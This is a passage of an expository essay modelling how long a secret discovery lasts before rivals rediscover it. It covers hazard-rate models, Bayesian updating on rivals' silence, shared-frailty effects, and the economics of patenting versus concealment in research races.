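All of these averages apply only if the second searcher eventually succeeds. *Distributional Competition* lets firms choose among probability distributions of breakthrough times, including some in which the breakthrough may never come. If a rival has any chance of never succeeding, the mean gap is infinite, so the median gap or the chance of rediscovery by a particular date is a better measure.

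### Enabling inputs in the discovery rate

A searcher's knowledge is mostly its own, but an enabling input, such as a new instrument, a published theorem or cheaper computing power, raises the hazard rate of everyone who can use it. A simple way to include it is to write the rediscovery rate as

h = h₀ × E^a × I^b,

where E is the total effort of the remaining searchers and I is the amount or quality of the input. Both are measured relative to today's levels, so h₀ is today's rate. The exponents a and b determine how strongly the rate responds. If a is 1, twice the effort gives twice the rate. If a is 1/2, it takes four times the effort.

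Because the terms multiply, neither the input nor effort has any effect without the other. In Doraszelski's formula, the terms add, so a firm with enough knowledge could make the discovery without further work. Doraszelski notes this weakness and suggests that multiplying the terms would give the leader more reason to keep working, which would bring the results closer to those of the staged models.

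One reason to expect *a* to be below 1 is diminishing returns within a laboratory. Grossman and Shapiro mention a limited supply of promising ideas and talented researchers. In their simulations, the cost of achieving a hazard rate rises as a power of that rate, ranging from 1.5 to 8. These powers correspond to values of *a* from 0.67 down to 0.13, so ten times the spending, apart from fixed costs, would raise the rate by a factor of between 4.6 and 1.3. They chose the range largely because of their computer's numerical limits, so it is not an estimate of how real laboratories behave. Vickers's calculations use the equivalent of *a* = 1/2.

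The other reason is duplicated work, which also reduces the effect of the discoverer leaving the search. Suppose five equal laboratories are searching and one succeeds in secret. If their rates simply add, the other four have 80% of the original combined rate. If the combined rate grows with the square root of the number of laboratories, they have 89% of it, because they were already trying much of what the discoverer did. The mean wait between the first and second successes is then 1.12 times the mean wait for the first, instead of 1.25 times.

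The exponent b is likely to be below 1 for similar reasons. A laboratory with twice the computing power can run twice as many experiments, but it has probably run the most promising ones already. Some of the work may also be unaffected by the input. Suppose a search has two stages, each expected to take one year, and a new tool makes the first stage ten times as fast. The expected total falls from 2 years to 1.1, so the search is 1.8 times as fast. Making the first stage a hundred times as fast would reduce the total only to 1.01 years. The value of b therefore falls as the input improves, and a fixed exponent is at best an approximation over a limited range.

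The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a discoverer could gain by discouraging rivals. When a is 1/2, halving the rivals' total effort lowers the rediscovery rate by only 29% and lengthens the mean wait by 41%. Taking away a necessary input has a much larger effect.

### Rates that keep growing

If an input improves steadily, the rediscovery rate grows even when no one joins the search or spends more. Suppose that the rate starts at h₀ and grows continuously at a rate g. The probability that the secret is still intact at time t is

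S(t) = exp(−h₀(exp(gt) − 1)/g),

and the median wait is

ln(1 + g ln 2 / h₀) / g.

This is the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to describe how the risk of death rises with age. A rate that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.69. If an input doubles every year and b is 1/2, the rate grows by 41% a year and g is about 0.35.

The table shows the results for an illustrative starting rate of 0.1 a year.

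| Rediscovery rate | Median wait | Chance of rediscovery in the first year | Chance that the secret lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.9 years | 10% | 61% |
| Grows with the square root of an input that doubles yearly | 3.5 years | 11% | 26% |
| Doubles yearly | 2.5 years | 13% | 1% |

Growth in the discovery rate makes little difference in the first year and a very large difference by the fifth, so someone can reasonably ignore it when planning to withhold a discovery for a few months, but not for five years. Growth can matter even if it stops early. If the rate doubles yearly for two years and then stays at 0.4, the median wait is still only 2.7 years.

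A rising discovery rate also reduces the benefit of having fewer rivals. With a constant rate, halving the number of equal, independent rivals doubles the median wait, from 6.9 to 13.9 years. If each rival's rate starts at the same level but doubles every year, halving their number extends the median only from 2.5 to 3.4 years, because the combined rate returns to its original starting level after one year.

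Errors in the starting rate matter less when the discovery rate grows quickly. If the true starting rate is 0.01 per year instead of 0.1, the median wait with a constant rate is 69 years instead of 6.9. If the rate doubles every year, the median wait is 5.6 years instead of 2.5. In a field with a fast-growing input, estimating how fast the rate grows may therefore be more useful than estimating its current level precisely.

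In a field whose discovery rate is rising, a long history of failure is weak evidence that the discovery will stay unmade. Suppose that the rate has doubled every year, is now 0.1 a year and will double again over the coming year. The cumulative hazard is 0.1/ln 2, or about 0.14, both for the whole past and for the next year, so the field is as likely to make the discovery in the next year as it was in its entire history.

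When discovery rates rise because everyone's tools improve, a newcomer can start with today's tools and may be at little disadvantage. The list of existing searchers is then a poor guide to who will make the discovery next. A late start matters more when rates rise because each laboratory learns from its own work, since a laboratory that starts three years late is then three years behind.

### Missing prerequisites

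Some inputs are necessary for a discovery, so the rediscovery rate is close to zero until they arrive and then jumps. Staged models follow the same pattern. In the two-stage race of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm cannot start work on the patentable design until it has made the preliminary discovery, however much it has spent. Once it makes that discovery, its chance of winning jumps, sometimes enough to make a more experienced rival drop out.

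Suppose that 20 laboratories are looking for something but lack an instrument needed to find it reliably. Their combined discovery rate is 0.01 a year, which allows for a lucky discovery without the instrument. After three years the instrument goes on sale, and the combined rate jumps to 0.5 a year. The median wait is 4.3 years, and nearly all of the chance of discovery comes after the instrument arrives. Projecting the initial rate forward would give a median of 69 years.

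Counting the searchers is also misleading here. With 40 laboratories, each as productive as before, the median wait would fall only from 4.3 years to 3.6, because they would all still be waiting for the instrument. If it arrived after one year instead of three, the median with 20 laboratories would be 2.4 years. A few laboratories that already have the instrument can pose a greater threat to the secret than a much larger number without it. Today's count also excludes laboratories that may join the search once the instrument makes success likely.

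The discoverer may have succeeded because it had an input that others lacked, such as a tool it built or an earlier result it never published. How long a rival takes to make the same discovery then depends heavily on whether the discoverer also withholds that input. If a rival needs two years on average to reproduce the tool and another two to make the discovery with it, the expected wait is four years. Publishing the tool while withholding the discovery cuts this to two. The cut could be even larger if the rival also responds as the follower does in Grossman and Shapiro's model. When the leader shares its intermediate result, the follower no longer has to reproduce it and also works harder, because it now has a better chance of winning.

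A rival may also lack a prerequisite because it can't yet afford it. Suppose a search requires a certain amount of computing power, the price of which halves every year, and the discoverer bought it as soon as it could afford to. A rival with half the discoverer's budget can afford the same amount one year later, and a rival with an eighth of the budget can afford it after three years, when the price has halved three times. Until a rival can buy the computing power, its chance of rediscovery is close to zero, however many researchers it employs.

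## Unknown difficulty and searchers who succeed together

The calculations so far have assumed known discovery rates, such as 0.1 a year for each rival, but in practice nobody knows the rate. A discoverer may think that rivals will need about two years if the problem is easy and about twenty if it is hard, but not know which it is. This uncertainty changes how long the secret is likely to last. It also makes one searcher's success evidence about the prospects of the others, since they are working on the same problem.

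### Why the estimated rate falls when nothing happens

Suppose the rivals' combined rediscovery rate is constant and is equally likely to be 0.5 a year (an easy problem) or 0.05 (a hard one). The expected rate at the start is the average, 0.275. An easy problem has a 63% chance of rediscovery within two years, and a hard one only a 10% chance. If two years pass without rediscovery, the probability that the problem is easy therefore falls from 50% to 29%, by Bayes' rule, and the expected rate falls to 0.18. After five years without rediscovery the expected rate is 0.09, and it eventually approaches 0.05.

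Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, shows that if the true rate is constant but unknown, the expected rate falls over time, whatever probabilities someone gave to the possible rates before seeing the evidence (the prior).

The same thing happens in populations. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, discuss released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. The rate can fall even if no individual reforms, because those most likely to reoffend do so early and leave the group. In one of their calculations, 80% of a group have a constant hazard rate of 0.06 and the rest have a constant rate of 0.01. By their formula, the average rate among those who remain falls from 0.05 to about 0.014 after 75 time units.

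In the staged models of the previous section, a searcher's rate of discovery rises as it works, so a long silence can mean that rediscovery is near. When the difficulty is unknown, a long silence also suggests that the discovery is hard to make, which raises the estimate of the time remaining. Silence is weaker evidence in fields where results arrive late. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026), who model research races with such lags, cite a median of 7.3 years from a new drug's first human trial to its approval. If rivals started seven-year experiments last year, their silence so far is almost no evidence about whether the experiments will work.

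### A Bayesian estimate after one success

The discoverer also has evidence that somebody has succeeded. Suppose that all searchers have the same constant rate, r, and that the discoverer's prior for r is a gamma distribution. Here the distribution describes uncertainty about the rate, rather than waiting times as in the staged models. Its two parameters are a shape and an amount of search, measured in searcher-years (one searcher working for one year). The mean rate is the shape divided by the searcher-years, so a prior with shape 1 and 10 searcher-years has a mean of 0.1 per year.

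Five searchers now work for two years, for a total of 10 searcher-years, and one of them succeeds. At a given rate r, the likelihood is proportional to r exp(−10r). The prior is proportional to exp(−10r), so the posterior is proportional to r exp(−20r), which is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and 20 searcher-years. In general, each success adds one to the shape, and each searcher-year adds one to the amount of search.

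If r were known, the chance that the other four had not succeeded after another s years would be exp(−4rs). Averaging this over the updated distribution gives

S(s) = (20 / (20 + 4s))².

*A general class of shared gamma frailty models for risk prediction* (2026), which studies attendance at breast cancer screening, uses the same average to turn individual risks into a population risk.

The median wait is 2.1 years, the mean is 5 years, and one case in twenty lasts beyond 17 years. The updated mean rate is still 0.1, but if the discoverer had been certain of that rate, the median would be 1.7 years, the mean 2.5, and one case in twenty would last beyond 7.5 years. The uncertainty hardly affects the chance of rediscovery in the first year, which is 31% instead of 33%, but it raises the chance that the secret lasts ten years from 2% to 11%.

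No single figure describes this distribution well. The chance of rediscovery before the mean of five years is 75%, compared with 63% when the rate is constant and known. The longest-lasting 5% of cases contribute about 40% of the mean, whereas the median does not reflect how long the secrets that outlast it will last. Giving the chance of rediscovery by each date that matters to the discoverer is more informative.

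The expected further wait also grows as the secret lasts. After five years without rediscovery, the median further wait is 4.1 years, about twice the initial median.

The next table repeats the calculation with different illustrative priors. The evidence is always one success by five searchers in two years.

| Prior for the rate per searcher | Median wait | Mean wait | One case in twenty lasts beyond |
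|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.1, shape 1 | 2.1 years | 5.0 years | 17 years |
| Mean 0.1, shape 4 (more confident) | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 10 years |
| Mean 0.1, shape 1/4 (less confident) | 2.3 years | 12.5 years | 31 years |
| Mean 0.4, shape 1 | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 11 years |
| Mean 0.025, shape 1 | 5.2 years | 12.5 years | 43 years |

With the prior mean fixed at 0.1, the discoverer's confidence barely affects the median but changes the mean fourfold. The prior mean matters more. The two priors in the last rows differ by a factor of 16, but the resulting medians differ only by a factor of 4 because updating on the evidence brings the estimates closer together. The long tail depends mostly on the prior, since a single success after two years is still consistent with a very low rate and a lucky discoverer.

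The estimated wait also depends on whether the discoverer's success is evidence of how fast the rivals will succeed. If the discoverer had a tool that nobody else has, the only relevant evidence is that four rivals worked for two years and failed. Under the prior with shape 1 and 10 searcher-years, the median wait is then 4.5 years instead of 2.1, and the mean is infinite. Whether the discoverer was typical of the field can therefore matter as much as the choice of prior.

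### Races over a problem that may have no solution

Searchers also adjust their effort as they update their beliefs about the task's difficulty. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, models a race in which the firms do not know the true success rate. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm falls behind but also learns that the task may be easier than it feared. In the models of Fudenberg and colleagues and of Harris and Vickers, a firm that falls behind tends to slow down or drop out. Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, explains that in Choi's model it can speed up instead.

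The leader's success is good news for the follower only if the follower knows about it. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, point out that Choi's firms cannot hide their progress. If the leader can hide its progress, only it learns that the stage is solvable, and its rivals carry on as if nobody had succeeded. A discoverer that withholds its finding therefore conceals both the method and the fact that one exists.

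Economists study how searchers learn from one another's failures in models of strategic experimentation. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, let each player divide its effort between a safe activity with a known return and a risky one that is either good for everyone or worthless for everyone. Players see each other's results. If p is their shared belief that the risky activity is good, and K players devote all their effort to it, each with success rate λ if it is good, then p falls at the rate

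Kλp(1 − p)

as long as nobody succeeds. The first success raises p to 1. With five searchers, an illustrative λ of 0.1 a year and a starting belief of 50%, the belief is down to 27% after two years of failure and 5% after six.

Because players can learn from each other's experiments, each is tempted to let the others do the work. Keller and colleagues find that when all players follow the same strategy, they give up at the same level of pessimism as a lone player would. The whole group therefore does no more unsuccessful work before quitting than a lone searcher. Ten laboratories that report their failures openly can thus abandon a solvable problem quite soon.

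Competing firms usually hide their failures. Akcigit and Liu's *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (2011) gives the example of drug companies, which try 5,000 to 10,000 compounds to find about five worth testing in people. A company that reaches a dead end tells nobody, so its rivals spend time and money reaching it too. In their model, secrecy can also make the weaker firm abandon a promising line too early, because it cannot tell whether a silent rival is still working or has found a dead end and left.

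A record of failed attempts can therefore be worth withholding along with the discovery. Suppose a rival has ten equally plausible approaches, of which one works, and needs three months to test each. The rival would succeed, on average, after 16.5 months. If the discoverer's notes leaked and ruled out six of the nine that fail, the average would drop to 7.5 months, even if the notes did not mention the successful approach.

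### One success as evidence that others are close

The searchers in the Bayesian example do not influence one another, but their success times are still related because the same unknown difficulty affects them all. This is a shared cause, meaning something that raises every searcher's rate at once. Other examples are a newly published result that points towards the discovery, a training method that suits the problem, and an AI tool that everyone uses. When a shared cause might be present, one searcher's success makes its presence more likely, which raises the estimated rate of everyone else.

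Medical statisticians call such models shared frailty models and use them for groups such as families, whose members may all have a high or a low risk for reasons that nobody has measured. Bardo and Unkel (2023), in *The shape of the relative frailty variance induced by discrete random effect distributions*, describe how to measure the strength of the connection. One divides a member's hazard rate, given that another member has just had the event, by its hazard rate given that nobody has. The ratio equals

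1 + variance / mean²,

where the variance and mean describe the uncertainty about the shared factor just before the event. If there is no uncertainty, the ratio is 1 and the event is uninformative.

For a gamma distribution with shape 1, the ratio is always 2. In the Bayesian example, two years of failure would have lowered the estimated rate per searcher from 0.1 to 0.05, but the success doubled it back to 0.1.

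A possible rate of zero means that the problem might be impossible. Bardo and Unkel prove that, if the possible rates are a list of separate values that includes zero, the ratio grows without limit as time passes without an event. In the example with a 50% starting belief, a success after two years multiplies the estimated rate of the others by 3.7, and one after six years multiplies it by 21. If the lowest possible rate is above zero, the ratio eventually falls back towards 1, because by then everyone is nearly sure that the problem is hard and attributes a single success to luck.

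How much a shared cause matters depends on how similar the searchers are. Suppose each method has a one in five chance of suiting the problem. A laboratory with a suitable method has a discovery rate of 0.5 a year, and one with an unsuitable method has a rate of 0.05. In one field, five laboratories trained their staff the same way and use the same method. In another, five laboratories use five unrelated methods. The expected rate per laboratory is 0.14 a year in both fields.

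If one of the similar laboratories succeeds almost at once, the chance that their method suits the problem rises from 20% to 71%, and each of the other laboratories' expected rates rises from 0.14 to 0.37. In the diverse field, a success shows that one method probably works but doesn't change the estimates for the other four.

| Illustrative result | Five similar laboratories | Five diverse laboratories |
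|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one succeeds in the first year | 36% | 47% |
| Chance of a second success within a year of an immediate first one | 67% | 39% |
| Median gap between the first and second success | 6 months | 17 months |
| Chance that all four others succeed within two years of the first | 11% | 0.2% |

The similar laboratories are less likely to make the discovery in the first year, because they all fail if their method is unsuitable. But once one of them has made it, the others tend to follow quickly. A discoverer whose rivals learned the same techniques from the same teachers should therefore expect a shorter delay than one who took an unusual route, even if the two fields seem equally productive.

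Ignoring a shared cause leads to the largest errors when estimating the chance of rare combinations of events, such as all four rivals succeeding within two years. Lenders face a similar problem when many companies might default together. *Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) found evidence of hidden common factors in US company defaults. At the high confidence levels that banks use, estimates that left out these factors understated extreme losses by a factor of ten. That figure is for loans, so it only suggests how large the error could be for discoveries.

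When searchers take different approaches, one searcher's success can also mean that the others are less likely to succeed. Akcigit and Liu describe a model by Chatterjee and Evans in which exactly one of two research lines can succeed. If a laboratory on that line succeeds in secret, a rival on the other line has no chance until it switches. The secret may then last much longer than it would if the searchers' chances of success were independent.

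### Falling estimates and falling effort

The Bayesian calculation treats the rivals' true rate of discovery as constant, and the discoverer's estimate of that rate falls the longer no rival announces the discovery. The true rate can also fall if rivals lose confidence and do less work. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, find that firms unsure of how easy an innovation is become more pessimistic as they fail, cut their research spending and may leave the race.

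In Hussain's model, a firm's research effort equals the effort it would make if it knew the problem was solvable, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to the problem being solvable. More rivals raise each firm's effort at first, as in Lee and Wilde's model. But more rivals also produce more failures, so confidence falls faster, and each firm eventually works less than it would with fewer rivals. In Hussain's model, the combined discovery rate for a solvable problem eventually settles at the firms' discount rate, however many firms there are. With a discount rate of 5%, that is 0.05 a year. This exact result relies on Reinganum's simplifying assumption about the prize's present value.

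Suppose five firms start with a 50% belief that a problem is solvable, and each would have a discovery rate of 0.1 a year if it were sure. With no discounting, each firm's actual rate on a solvable problem starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.039 after two years. One firm then succeeds in secret. The other four assume they would have heard of any success, so they keep losing confidence, and the median wait for the second success is 6 years. It would be 4.4 years if their rates stayed at 0.039, and 1.7 years if they found out the problem was solvable. The discoverer already knows it is solvable, so the rate falls because the other firms lose confidence, not because of anything the discoverer learns.

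Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, find that firms may experiment too much on low-value products and stop too early on high-value ones, so a large prize does not guarantee that rivals will persist. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players see each other's experiments but not the results. A player may continue after failing, because the others could take this as a sign of success and experiment more themselves. Players in that model sometimes experiment too much but never too little.

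The two kinds of decline affect a secret differently. If rivals have given up on a solvable problem, a rumour that someone has solved it could bring them back, and the rediscovery rate would jump. If they are still working at full pace and the problem is hard, the same rumour would change much less. Hussain gives an example of how quickly effort can rise and fall. When two scientists at the University of Utah announced in 1989 that they had achieved cold fusion, many laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment. Most failed, and research on cold fusion tapered off.

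The discoverer cannot tell from silence alone which kind of decline is happening. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, could tell them apart for the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jets because each aircraft had many failures. The failure rate seemed to fall over time in the pooled data but was constant for each aircraft. A discovery has only one first rediscovery, so the discoverer has no such record and has to look directly at the rivals' effort, for example whether they are still hiring, buying equipment and publishing related work.

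Better tools can also raise the true rate while the discovery stays secret. If the rivals' rate in the Bayesian example doubled every year after the discovery, the median wait would fall from 2.1 years to 1.3, and one case in twenty would last beyond 3.7 years instead of 17. The long tail shrinks because a low starting rate matters less when the rate keeps growing.

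## Why discoverers keep silent and what rivals infer

The calculations so far assume that the discoverer stays silent. A discoverer decides whether to do so partly by guessing how soon others will catch up, and its rivals decide how hard to search partly by guessing whether someone has already succeeded. Economists have modelled both decisions, mostly for firms that could patent the discovery instead.

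### Secrecy or a patent

A patent gives its owner exclusive rights for a limited time, but the owner has to publish how the invention works. Firms often prefer to keep that secret. Surveys put secrecy at or near the top of the methods firms use to protect inventions, ahead of patents, as Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025) note in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*.

One reason discoverers keep silent is that rivals may be able to copy an invention profitably despite a patent. Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski (1985), in *Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms*, model a firm in this position that also knows more than its rivals about how much they could earn by competing with it. Its decision to patent can reveal some of this knowledge, so the firm may do better to stay silent.

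Secrecy can also protect a head start. In a model by Scotchmer and Green (1990), two firms race through two stages, and the second invention replaces the first in the market. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) explain in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* that a firm in this model sometimes leaves the first invention unpatented to gain an advantage in the race for the second. They add that the result depends on this replacement. If the two inventions could sell side by side and the same firms competed in every race, no firm would wait longer to patent than is best for society.

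An inventor who keeps an invention secret risks someone else rediscovering and patenting it. *The Patent System as a Tool for Eroding Market Power* (Gabrovski, 2017) models firms that choose projects from a common pool of ideas. Publishing an invention removes the idea from the pool, but keeping it secret leaves the idea there for others to find. If there are θ firms per idea on average, the chance that at least one firm picks a particular idea in a given period is 1 − exp(−θ). With one firm for every five ideas, that is 18%.

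In some legal systems, a rediscoverer who patents the idea can stop the original inventor from using it. Gabrovski shows that this threat can lead firms to patent even when a patent protects them for less time than secrecy would in a world without patents. Laws that let earlier users keep using the idea make secrecy safer.

### How long to hide a discovery that is still improving

Hopenhayn and Squintani model firms that intend to patent eventually but can choose when. Each firm has N rivals and makes breakthroughs, unseen by anyone else, at a constant rate λ. After its breakthrough, a firm keeps improving the invention in secret, with diminishing returns. The first firm to patent ends the race.

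Let U(t) be what a firm gets by patenting t years after its breakthrough, L what it gets if a rival patents first, c its yearly research cost and r the interest rate. The firm should patent at the time T when

U′(T) = rU(T) + c + Nλ(U(T) − L).

The left side is what the firm gains per year by improving the invention further. The right side is what it loses by waiting: interest on the money it could already have had, the expense of another year of research, and the risk of losing the race.

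The risk term uses Nλ because, in equilibrium, all firms hide their breakthroughs for the same period of T years. A rival that patents today had its breakthrough T years ago, and rivals' breakthroughs occur at a combined rate of Nλ. A firm therefore faces a steady risk of being overtaken by rivals whose progress it cannot see.

Suppose, for example, that t years after the breakthrough the invention is worth a fraction 1 − exp(−0.5t) of its eventual maximum, λ is 0.1 a year, the interest rate is 5%, and research costs and losers' payoffs are zero.

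| Rivals | Time the firm hides its breakthrough | Share of maximum value when it patents | Chance that a rival has also made the breakthrough by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 years | 91% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.9 years | 77% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.5 years | 53% | 45% |
| 9 | 0.8 years | 34% | 53% |

When firms have more rivals, they keep a discovery secret for less time and patent it in a less finished state. With four rivals, there is a 45% chance (last column) that at least one of them already has the same breakthrough when the first firm patents it. The race then ends and the rival may never report what it had, so patent records can miss rediscoveries.

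Hopenhayn and Squintani's main historical example is Alexander Graham Bell's telephone. Bell knew that competitors were filing patent applications and rushed to file his own before he had finished the invention. Elisha Gray filed a notice of a similar invention the same day.

Fear of being overtaken can make firms patent too early from society's point of view, but other incentives can make them patent too late. A firm ignores its rivals' research spending, which it could end by patenting. A firm that expects to leave the field also has no reason to care what others could build on its work. Stronger patents can either shorten or lengthen secrecy, because they raise the rewards both for patenting an invention now and for improving it before patenting.

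### A calibration for seed breeding

Hopenhayn and Squintani apply a repeated version of this race to US seed breeding in the late 1980s. They assume four equal firms and an average of six years before a new variety begins to gain value. In the model, firms spend an average of 7.76 years on research before patenting, while the best duration for society would be 11.12 years, 43% longer.

The six years before the breakthrough are the same in both cases, so the time a firm hides its breakthrough would nearly triple, from 1.8 years to 5.1. With the longer secrecy that the model recommends, the chance that at least one of the firm's three rivals has secretly made the same breakthrough by the end of that time would rise from 59% to 92%, by the model's formulas.

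In the model, a weaker patent gives its holder a smaller share of an invention's value to society. Cutting the share from 76% to 60% keeps all four firms in the race and raises social welfare by about 5%. Cutting it to 34% leaves only two firms in the race and raises welfare by 46%. Most of the 46% gain comes from having fewer rivals, which lets the remaining firms take their time.

These figures depend on an assumed curve for how a hidden variety's value grows. Hopenhayn and Squintani chose the curve so that the model would come close to the average research time in the data, 7.9 years, and to an estimated private return of 32%. In the best-fitting version, a hidden variety gains the same amount of value every year. If real varieties stop improving after a few years, the best time to patent is probably earlier than 11 years. Hopenhayn and Squintani report that their conclusions hold when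 they vary the parameters, but they have no direct evidence of how a variety's value grows or of breeders patenting early out of fear.

### Hiding an intermediate discovery

In Kim and Poggi's (2025) *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, the hidden discovery is a tool for making the product that firms are racing to develop. In their example, a company could develop a Covid-19 vaccine with the established viral-vector method, or first work out how to use messenger RNA and then develop one faster.

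Two firms race for a single prize. Each can develop the product with the old technology or do research to find the new one. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and license it to its rival, or hide it and use it alone.

Suppose that developing the product takes an average of five years with the old technology and one year with the new one, and that finding the new technology takes an average of two and a half years. Both firms then start by looking for the new technology. If one firm sees that its rival has found it, the firm does better to switch to the old technology and hope for a quick success than to continue the research, because the rival will probably finish within a year or so.

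If the discoverer hides the technology, the other firm does not know that it should switch. It keeps looking for something its rival already has, which improves the discoverer's chance of winning.

| What happens after one firm finds the new technology | Mean time until either firm has the product |
|---|---|
| It licenses the technology to its rival | 1.75 years |
| It keeps the technology, but its rival knows and switches | 2.08 years |
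| It hides the technology, and its rival keeps researching | 2.11 years |

Concealment slows development because the technology isn't shared and because the rival misdirects its effort. In this example, most of the lost time comes from the lack of sharing, and only about nine days come from the misdirected effort.

Kim and Poggi find that firms always hide the technology only if the prize is large and the law protects prior users well. With strong protection, a firm that hides the technology can probably keep using it if its rival later patents it. The size of the prize matters because part of the licence fee reflects the research costs that a quicker finish saves, so the fee grows more slowly than the prize. When the prize is large enough, the fee no longer makes up for giving up a better chance of winning.

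With the illustrative numbers, Kim and Poggi's formulas imply that firms reliably patent and license the technology if the prior-use defence succeeds no more than 75% of the time. If the defence always succeeds, firms do so only when the prize is less than 5.8 times the expected cost of developing the product with the old technology. They conceal fully only if the prize is at least that large. In a middle range, neither outcome is stable, and Kim and Poggi expect firms to patent some of the time.

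The model has just two firms and a prize that only one can win. A bigger prize might not lead to more secrecy if the second finder could also profit.

### How secrecy and rivals' search affect each other

Hopenhayn and Squintani treat the rivals' breakthrough rate as fixed. But if firms commonly hide breakthroughs, each firm has reason to suspect that it has already lost the race, and it may search less. Less searching lowers the breakthrough rate, which makes hiding safer, so firms hide for longer. A model that includes this effect has to solve for the length of secrecy and the rediscovery rate together.

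Return to the example with four rivals, and let H be their combined breakthrough rate. If every firm hides a breakthrough for T years, the chance that none of the four is hiding one is exp(−HT). Suppose that each firm would have a breakthrough rate of 0.1 a year if it were sure that nobody else had succeeded, and that it reduces its effort in proportion to its doubts. Then

H = 0.4 × exp(−HT),

while the earlier rule for when to patent gives

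T = 2 × ln(1 + 0.5/(0.05 + H)).

Both equations hold when H is about 0.25 a year and T is about 2 years. With fixed effort, H was 0.4 a year and T was 1.5 years. Allowing for suspicion therefore means that a firm chooses to hide its breakthrough for longer, and the average wait for a rival to make the same breakthrough rises from 2.5 years to 4.1.

The rule for reducing effort is only an assumption, and it would not fit searchers such as intelligence agencies, which may lose little by coming second.

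Secrecy can also keep the rediscovery rate high. In the example based on Kim and Poggi's model, the uninformed rival keeps looking for the new technology and finds it at a rate of 0.4 a year. It would stop looking if it knew the discoverer had the technology. The discoverer accepts a greater risk of rediscovery because a rival that is still researching is less likely to finish the product first.

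### What silence tells rivals

How much rivals can learn from silence depends on how often a successful discoverer would stay silent. Let θ be the probability they gave to another laboratory having made the discovery, and q the probability that such a laboratory would say nothing. If they hear nothing, the probability becomes

θq / (1 − θ + θq).

This rearranges a formula that Angenendt and Ganglmair use. If θ is 50% and a successful laboratory would stay silent only 10% of the time, silence lowers the probability to 9%. If it would stay silent 90% of the time, the probability only falls to 47%. Silence is therefore good evidence that a university department that publishes everything has found nothing, but almost no evidence about an intelligence agency.

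Rivals can also watch for products. In Kim and Poggi's model, the longer a rival has been researching, the more likely it is to have found the new technology. But if it had found the technology, it would probably have finished the product by now. If p is the probability that a rival has the technology, μ the rate at which it finds the technology and λ the rate at which it then finishes the product, p changes at the rate

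(1 − p)(μ − λp)

while the race continues. With the earlier numbers, μ is 0.4 and λ is 1. The probability is 23% after one year and 36% after three, and it never exceeds 40%, however long the race lasts. A discovery that takes many years to turn into a visible product would leave rivals much more suspicious.

Silence can also be a sign of failure. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that study the same risky project, keep at least some of their failures private and compete to invest first. If a rival would have invested by a certain date unless it had found a problem, its inactivity after that date is evidence against the project. The firm that invests first may then do so only because the others know of a problem that it does not. Firms in the model respond by making their investment dates unpredictable, which makes silence harder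 to interpret.

Bobtcheff and colleagues cite Krieger (2021), who found that drug companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival with similar technology abandoned its own, even though they then had less competition. When failures are hidden, a rival may mistake a hidden success for a failure and give up.

### Announcing that a discovery exists

A discoverer can publish its method, announce only that it has a result, or say nothing. Publication ends the search, and rivals then need only time to learn the method. After an announcement without the method, rivals must still find it themselves, but they know that it exists and that someone else has it. Knowing that it exists can encourage them to search harder, while knowing that someone else has it can discourage them.

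Suppose a rival chooses how much effort, u, to put into a problem. If the problem is solvable, the rival solves it at rate u. It thinks this has probability p, a solution would be worth W to it, and effort costs ku²/2 a year, so that each extra unit costs more than the last. Ignoring how the future of the race affects its choice, the rival maximises

puW − ku²/2,

which gives u = pW/k. If the problem is in fact solvable, this is also the rate at which the rival solves it.

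A credible announcement raises p to 1. It may also reduce the value of a solution, because the rival can now only come second. If a share s of the value is left, the rate changes from pW/k to sW/k, so the announcement multiplies it by

s / p.

It speeds up rediscovery if s is larger than p and slows it down if s is smaller. The table starts from an illustrative rate of 0.1 a year, which gives a median wait of 6.9 years.

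| Rivals' earlier belief that the problem was solvable | Share of the value left for a second finder | Rate after the announcement | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 0.50 a year | 1.4 years |
| 20% | Half | 0.25 a year | 2.8 years |
| 90% | All | 0.11 a year | 6.2 years |
| 90% | Half | 0.06 a year | 12.5 years |

If the first finder has taken the whole prize, s is zero and rivals stop. An announcement most endangers a secret when rivals had thought the problem hopeless but would still gain from coming second. A product launch can have the same effect, as with OpenAI's reasoning models.

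Hints about the method raise a rival's discovery rate by more than this formula suggests. If a hint makes each unit of effort twice as productive, the rival also has a reason to put in twice as much effort, so its discovery rate quadruples. A rival with a fixed number of specialists cannot expand so easily, so a hint comes closer to doubling its rate. In *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004), imitation similarly depends on what the imitator infers about the innovator's advance from a partial disclosure.

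Angenendt and Ganglmair study announcements of pending patents, which reveal that a technology exists before the patent office publishes its details. Their follower has to decide whether to pay for a research project of its own. It estimates its chance of success as

(1 − τ)θ + τθ̂,

where θ is the chance before any news, θ̂ is its current belief that the leader has succeeded, and τ measures how closely the prospects of the two projects are related. In their numerical example θ is 50%. An announcement raises θ̂ to 1, and the follower's chance of success to 60% if τ is 0.2 and 90% if τ is 0.8.

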